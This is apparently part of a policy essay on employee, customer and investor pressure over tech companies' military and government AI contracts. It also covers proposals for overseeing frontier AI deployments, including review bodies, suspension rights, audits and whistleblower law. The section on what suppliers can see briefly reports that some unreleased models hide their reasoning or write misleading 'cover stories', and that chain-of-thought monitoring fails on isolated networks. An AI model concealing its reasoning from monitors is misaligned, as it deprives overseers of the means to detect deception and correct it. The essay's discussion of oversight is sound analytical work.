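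Leaks have a better record than most other forms of pressure. They came before the changes at Google in 2018 and at Microsoft in 2025. Leaks also exposed the terms of Nimbus, but the terms didn't change, probably because Google had signed away most of its options. Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers and found 153, of which 33 were anonymous leaks and another 33 were petitions or other quiet internal protests. Leaks are probably overrepresented in this count, because newspapers are much more likely to report what is leaked to them than a petition that stays inside the company.

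Directors and shareholders have no clear success in the cases compared. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, suggests a slower effect in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*. A company that agrees to publish a social responsibility report has to hire people who understand the subject, often former activists, and they can make later reforms possible. The table would not show such an effect.

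Only one company, OpenAI, made a clear change after pressure from customers, and such pressure failed at Salesforce and GitHub. Boag and colleagues note that about 700 developers supported the GitHub employees who opposed the company's ICE contract, while tens of millions used the service. OpenAI's users could do more damage because many were leaving at once for the same competitor.

### Research on boycotts and press coverage

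*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined why some boycotted companies give in. About 25% did, according to a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network. Companies were most likely to concede if their reputation had already declined or they faced a lot of negative coverage. Lost sales seem to matter less. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and that media attention predicts success better than the number of signatures or participating consumers.

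Investors react to coverage as well. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, with 177 targets in the main analysis. King compared each company's share price over two days with the price predicted from the wider market, and counted further newspaper articles over the next six months. The price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Earlier work by King and the sociologist Sarah Soule similarly found that media coverage of protests affected share prices, but the size of the protests did not (*Study finds that social protests hurt stock prices* (2007)).

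These findings help explain why a newspaper report led Microsoft to act when a year of protest hadn't. They also suggest that coverage may have hurt OpenAI more than lost subscriptions did, although its users left so visibly that their departure also made the news.

But most of the boycotts in King's data were about issues very different from military contracts. Religious grievances were the most common (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%). Every boycott had appeared in at least one of five national newspapers, so the data leave out campaigns that reporters ignored. Serious misconduct may also attract heavy coverage and separately force a concession, which would make coverage look more powerful than it is.

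Companies can also answer bad press without conceding. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) looked at 221 boycotts and found that companies publicised more of their good works afterwards, especially when coverage was heavy. Salesforce's $1 million for separated families looks like an example, since the company kept its border contract. This is a reason to be wary of counting a new policy as a success before it has affected a sale.

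### Rival explanations

The size of the contract explains part of the pattern. Google, Chef, Amazon and Capgemini all gave up little revenue, while Nimbus and the headset were worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Boag and colleagues, drawing on the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, argue that expensive concessions take more power to win. One of their own successes fits this well. In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that would identify people by religion or national origin, and Google, Microsoft, IBM and others then made similar commitments, giving up a product that the government hadn't ordered.

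But companies don't always give in when a contract is small. Microsoft kept a $19.4 million contract with ICE in the same summer that Google gave up one worth about $15 million. Amazon kept its tiny police business through two years of protest. A contract's small size seems to make it easier for a company to give in once something else has made the contract hard to keep.

The most common explanation for the early successes was that staff were scarce. Belfield noted that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and quoted Demis Hassabis's 2019 advice to researchers to "vote with their feet". A small British survey found that 16% of people in AI had left an employer over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Google would have had reason to take such departures seriously.

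Yet Microsoft and Amazon were hiring from much the same pool in 2018 and 2019, and neither gave up its contract. Scarcity of talent therefore can't explain on its own why Google acted differently, though Google may have depended more on researchers who cared about the issue. Belfield also suggested that military AI might require the consent of employees as well as that of managers and the government. By 2026 Google clearly no longer needed its employees' consent, since it signed the Gemini agreement without it. Ordinary engineers probably had less leverage by then, though stars such as Jeff Dean had probably kept theirs.

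If a competitor would take over the work, managers can argue that leaving achieves nothing, but a customer with no other supplier should have to bargain. The cases are a poor test of whether having a ready competitor keeps companies in contracts, because nearly every customer had another supplier available whether the company stayed or left. The only real evidence that customers bargain when they lack alternatives is that the Pentagon was flexible with OpenAI when it had just cut off Anthropic, and that flexibility may have had other causes.

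A customer's breach of existing terms better explains Microsoft's decision. A company that enforces its own rules can act without appearing to give in to protesters, and its lawyers may advise it to. No other company in the table said that its customer had broken the rules. This may be because the customers complied, because the companies couldn't see what they were doing, or because the rules didn't apply, as with the standard terms under Nimbus. Microsoft is a single case, but if breaches do lead companies to act, contracts that override a supplier's policy remove one of the few ways to win a concession.

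The customer's power to retaliate probably mattered much more in 2026 than before, as Anthropic experienced. Capgemini and OpenAI nevertheless made concessions early that year. Capgemini could give up its ICE work more easily because it is French and earned very little from the unit involved, and OpenAI changed its terms with the Pentagon's agreement. Fear of retaliation therefore seems more likely to deter a company from refusing outright than from asking for limits.

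Resisting protesters may not keep government customers happy either. McDonnell and colleagues found that the US government awarded fewer contracts to companies after a boycott. Pentagon officials reportedly had doubts about Google in early 2026, which fits this pattern.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

There are thirteen possible causes (eight levers and five rival explanations) and only eleven cases. No statistical method could separate the causes' effects, particularly since campaigners usually use several levers at once. Comparing the cases can rule out simple claims, such as that a petition is enough or that companies always give up small contracts, but it can't measure how much each cause contributed.

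The share of concessions is also misleadingly high. Companies conceded in six of the eleven cases, or 55%. That is more than twice the rate in King's study of boycotts, which itself left out boycotts that the national press didn't cover. Writers return to Maven because Google gave way, and petitions that managers ignored are mostly forgotten.

Larger archives reduce this problem but don't remove it. Abdalla started with 11,859 newspaper articles and found that only about 40% of the resulting actions overlapped with those in Collective Action in Tech, an archive that Tan and Nedzhvetskaya built from news reports. Part of the gap exists because Collective Action in Tech leaves out individual acts, such as a lone resignation, but the rest suggests that each archive misses many actions. The studies by Boag and colleagues and by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan both used Collective Action in Tech, so their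 findings aren't independent. The archive also relies on English-language news, and 84% of its entries up to 2020 come from the United States, Canada, Europe or the internet.

Activism may not have declined. Abdalla counted fewer actions at Google and Microsoft after a peak in the late 2010s, but this could be because dismissals frightened people or because newspapers reported fewer actions. Only 22 of the 153 actions concerned Palestine or opposition to war, so the trend mostly reflects disputes over pay, working conditions and discrimination.

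The most serious gap in the evidence may be refusals that companies never make public. Outsiders know that Microsoft turned down police work before 2020 only because the company chose to mention it, and they know about the ethics review before Google left the drone-swarm contest only because reporters saw internal records. Employees have more influence than the public cases suggest if managers often decline work after a few engineers or reviewers object in private, and less if most private objections end the way Alex Turner's did.

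## What this means for oversight of frontier AI deployments

Alex Turner's campaign at Google didn't stop the Pentagon deal, but it produced a detailed proposal for how a company could decide where to allow its frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). Much of the proposal deals with the fact that employees and suppliers often can't see what the customer is doing, which weakens every way of influencing a company's decisions.

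### What a supplier can see

In the earlier cases, people usually had something specific to object to. Google's engineers knew about Maven because colleagues were building it, and Microsoft learned from The Guardian which unit was storing what kind of data. Employees know much less about how the military uses a general-purpose model on a classified network, because they don't have to build anything for a particular operation and the military's requests never reach the supplier.

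In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner wrote that Anthropic's chief executive still didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Employees who don't know how a model was used can only object to the contract in general, and managers can reply that most of the uses are probably harmless.

Turner thinks isolated networks also make the model itself harder to control. Developers try to catch deception partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google can't do this on a network that sends nothing back, and Turner expects that the military won't have trained people doing it by default. He wants the military to develop its own expertise rather than have Google's engineers read military secrets.

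Even where somebody can read the chain of thought, it may not be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that people familiar with the strongest unreleased models said some of them hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story".

If the supplier can't check, the Pentagon has to, and Judge Rita Lin relied on the Pentagon's testing when she ruled for Anthropic. But the January strategy that required "any lawful use" clauses also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing and security approvals, according to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*. The clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government, which is harder to defend when the same strategy makes the government's own checks easier to skip.

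### Turner's framework

Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is a generic version of the proposal he took to Jeff Dean. It sets two standards for sales of AI to armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and immigration agencies, at home or abroad:

1. A person must make an independent judgement about each use of force. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to assess them fails this standard, even if an officer nominally approves each one. Automatic defences against incoming missiles are exempt.
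2. Agencies may not use the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people they weren't already investigating. This includes data they buy from brokers. Profiling an American citizen, or anyone on US soil, requires a judge's approval for that person. The rules are looser for foreigners in war zones.

The second standard would rule out the lawful but intrusive profiling that worried Anthropic's Dario Amodei. To make both standards enforceable, Turner limits what a customer may do according to where the model runs:

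| Where the model runs | Can the supplier monitor and suspend it? | What Turner would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | Yes | Any use that meets both standards |
| Customer's site, connected to the supplier | Yes, while the connection lasts | Any use that meets both standards |
| Isolated network | No | Only uses unrelated to targeting or profiling, such as maintenance or translation |

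On isolated networks, the customer would get a specialised model with other abilities removed, under a licence that expires after 12 months. Turner accepts that a determined user might restore those abilities. He only wants restoring them to be more trouble than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere.

The Unit 8200 case shows two gaps in this design. Turner leaves ordinary cloud storage out of the framework, so it wouldn't cover an archive of intercepted phone calls until somebody used the company's AI on the recordings. He also treats translation as safe for isolated networks, but a model that can translate a repair manual can also translate a phone call, and the Israeli military reportedly used Azure to translate intercepted material.

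### Review before signing

Objecting is easiest in a review before signing, because the company can still walk away without breaking an agreement. Google and Microsoft both have some form of this review. Google left the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review but signed Nimbus despite its own staff's warnings, so a review can work, but managers can also ignore it. Reviewers also have little to assess when a contract allows "any lawful use."

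Under Turner's proposal, a seven-member body would review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that work with government customers, and one from a field such as law or ethics. They would have ten business days, which they could extend by another ten. They couldn't block a contract. The chief scientist or chief executive could overrule them but would have to explain why in writing, and the company would tell all its AI staff once a year how often the body had been overruled.

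Managers are more likely to accept a count of overrides than a veto, but a count gives employees little to organise around. They would learn how many times managers had overruled the reviewers, but not on which contracts, and perhaps only months after the signing. It would probably matter more to let anyone assigned to a government deployment ask whether it complied with the standards, and refuse to keep working on it if managers had overruled a finding that it didn't. This is close to the right of refusal that DeepMind's union organisers want, though it covers far fewer people.

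Turner also wants a company lawyer to attend the reviewers' discussions, so that attorney-client privilege keeps their findings out of court unless the company chooses to release them. That makes the proposal more attractive to managers, but a person harmed by the product might see only the findings that help the company. The privilege may not apply, because a lawyer's presence doesn't automatically make a discussion privileged.

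The framework depends heavily on a chief scientist willing to appoint credible reviewers. Dean, whom Turner had in mind, has since left Google. Turner planned for such a departure, and the body's chair would have inherited Dean's powers. But managers could still have dissolved the body by giving AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

### Suspension and usage audits

A right to suspend service lets a supplier act on a breach without waiting for the contract to end. Microsoft used its standard terms to do this against Unit 8200. The Nimbus contract reportedly forbids suspension, and the Trump administration's June memorandum requires official approval before it. Turner proposes that the company keep the technical ability to cut off a user within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting a breach. The chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to use it, and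 could disable only some functions if a full shutdown would endanger people.

This power would create a legal risk that Turner doesn't discuss. Anthropic defended itself against the Pentagon partly by saying it had no "kill switch" for Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A company with a 72-hour switch couldn't make that argument. Under Lin's reading of the law, a supplier that disclosed the switch in its contract would probably still be protected. The appeals court in Washington might well disagree, since it upheld the other designation partly because it feared sudden shutdowns.

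Suspension also requires the supplier to notice the breach. OpenAI's arrangement is the closest to Turner's first tier. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety systems and with cleared employees "in the loop". That is considerably better than no access, but outsiders can't learn from that phrase what those employees can see or whom they may tell.

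The type of contract may add to the uncertainty. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon signed its AI deals as "other transactions", which fall outside the main federal contracting rules. If so, the safeguards and the dispute procedure are whatever the two sides wrote down, and outsiders can't judge whether a limit is enforceable, as Lawfare pointed out.

The government may also claim the records that an auditor would need. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted a clause that counted logs and other information generated by government use as government data, according to Lawfare. A supplier might then have needed permission to search its own logs for misuse. The agency narrowed the clause substantially in June but left several important terms undefined, according to a later Lawfare article. Even with full access to the logs, an auditor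 may learn little, because logs can show how much a customer uses a service without showing why.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

Employees sometimes know things about a deployment that the logs don't record. Microsoft reportedly gave Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, and some of its engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, according to IHRB. The first review missed this, and Microsoft has since opened an anonymous reporting channel.

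Turner's version would send reports to compliance staff who have no responsibility for defence revenue and must assess each one within ten business days. On classified programmes, reviewers with security clearances would write an unclassified summary for reviewers without them. He argues that the government can't classify such a summary, because it is the company's judgement of its own product. This is probably the weakest legal claim in the proposal. US rules treat a paraphrase of classified information as classified, and officials could say that a finding of "non-compliant" reveals how they use the model.

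Whistleblower law offers some protection, but it fits these contracts poorly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the definition of such a danger excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. The Act would not protect an engineer who reported Pentagon profiling of Americans that they believed was legal but wrong.

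An older federal statute protects defence contractors' employees who report illegality, abuse of authority or a serious danger to public safety in connection with a Pentagon contract. It covers reports to Congress, an inspector general and some other officials, but not leaks to newspapers. That gap is significant because leaks to the press have changed more decisions than internal complaints.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current staff, former employees and contractors, and sometimes people who go public after the authorities fail to act. However, the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so someone reporting a purely military system would need to rely on other laws.

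### Outside auditors and the White House Accord

An outside auditor can check a company's claims without depending on its managers for promotion. But a company that hires its own auditor also decides what the auditor examines and what to publish. Microsoft, for example, published only a short summary of the outside inquiry into Unit 8200. Turner proposes that the company and its government customer agree on a neutral auditor. This would prevent either side from picking a friendly firm on its own, but it would also let the customer reject a strict one.

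The largest commitment to outside audits so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

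On 3 December the administration and the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set dates, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

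Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

The accord will probably do little to settle disputes over sensitive contracts, because it covers dangerous capabilities and models that break into computer systems, not what customers do with a model that works as intended. An auditor could approve Gemini without asking how the Pentagon uses it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but didn't sign. These two companies reportedly stored, or were expected to store, Unit 8200's recordings. The administration also has a conflict of interest, because Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair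 of the task force that agreed on the dates.

Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes that legislators create independent technical bodies with security clearances to verify that contractual safeguards work in classified deployments. Such a body could inspect deployments that neither the supplier nor a company's auditor can access. It would need a legislature willing to set it up and protect it from the agencies it inspects, and it could publish only part of its findings.

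### Whether the Pentagon would accept such terms

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would refuse his framework, and he expects that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. But he argues that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier.

A joint refusal by the leading suppliers was plausible in February, when the Pentagon was about to lose Claude and needed a replacement. It is much less plausible now that several companies have signed. It would also carry risks, since the government has already shown how it may treat one company that refuses. Punishing all the leading suppliers at once would have been far harder, though.

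The objection is weaker than it looks for two reasons. OpenAI said it had obtained cloud-only deployment and control of its safety systems under the same January directive, so the Pentagon has accepted at least some of Turner's terms with one supplier. And Google could adopt much of the framework without any customer's consent. It could appoint reviewers, count overrides and let engineers leave a non-compliant project. It could also apply the full standards to contracts with police departments and foreign armies, which Hegseth's directive doesn't cover. These steps would help employees learn about a contract before managers sign it, though they wouldn't let anyone see inside a classified network.

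### From contracts to release decisions

Employees at AI companies now also object to releasing some models at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

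In some ways, staff can influence a model's release more easily than a classified contract. They work with the model before any customer does, so they can raise specific objections before its release. Managers can delay a release without breaking an agreement, and they say they share some of the concern. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

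These statements aren't evidence that staff pressure worked. Models that are hard to contain in tests would alarm managers as well as researchers, so the same test results could explain both the dissent and the delays.

Holding back a model could also cost a company much more than giving up a contract. A frontier model is an AI company's main product, and a competitor may release a similar one within months. Since companies have mostly conceded when doing so cost them little, staff seem more likely to win a delay or extra safeguards for a model than a decision never to release it.

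One option under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would avoid some risks of public release but also remove most outside pressure, because users can't boycott a model they can't use. Employees would be almost the only people able to object. California's whistleblower protections would then matter more than they do for military contracts, because they cover catastrophic risks from a developer's own use of a model.

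### Who should decide

The case for leaving these decisions to elected governments is that voters can remove those governments, which are also responsible for defending the country. Neither is true of a handful of executives or a few thousand engineers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane made a related argument in June, saying that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions". The case is strong for laws that a legislature has debated, but weaker for a clause that one department wrote for its own purchases, because the department is then both the customer and the author of the rules. People in other countries also have no vote, even if the military uses the model on them.

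Company leaders know more than officials about where their models fail, and in a market economy they normally decide what to sell and to whom, but they also profit from the sale. Demis Hassabis, who once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, later concluded that such a board probably wouldn't do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He preferred mutual trust and a seat at the table. Turner replies that executives face the same pressure, own shares in the company, have colleagues to please and don't have to disclose anything. Turner's argument is stronger in Google's case, because Hassabis's seat at the table produced no binding limits in the Pentagon deal. Anthropic's leaders did hold to their limits, so leaders can be reliable, but outsiders have no good way of knowing in advance which ones will be. Hassabis has since called for a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled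 on the regulator that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

The people who build the systems are often the first to notice a problem, and only they can refuse to do their work. But they have no public mandate, they disagree with one another, and knowing about a misuse doesn't guarantee that they will report it, as Microsoft found in Israel. Their knowledge is a good reason to listen to them before signing a contract and to protect them when they report a danger, but it doesn't give them a general right to decide what the military may do.

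Open Magazine's *The Claude War* observed that the court cases over Anthropic didn't settle whether a company can tell a military how to fight. So far the question has been less stark because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. If one company's models got so far ahead that the military had no real alternative, the company's refusal would amount to national policy, and the public would have a much better case for insisting that Congress write the limits first.
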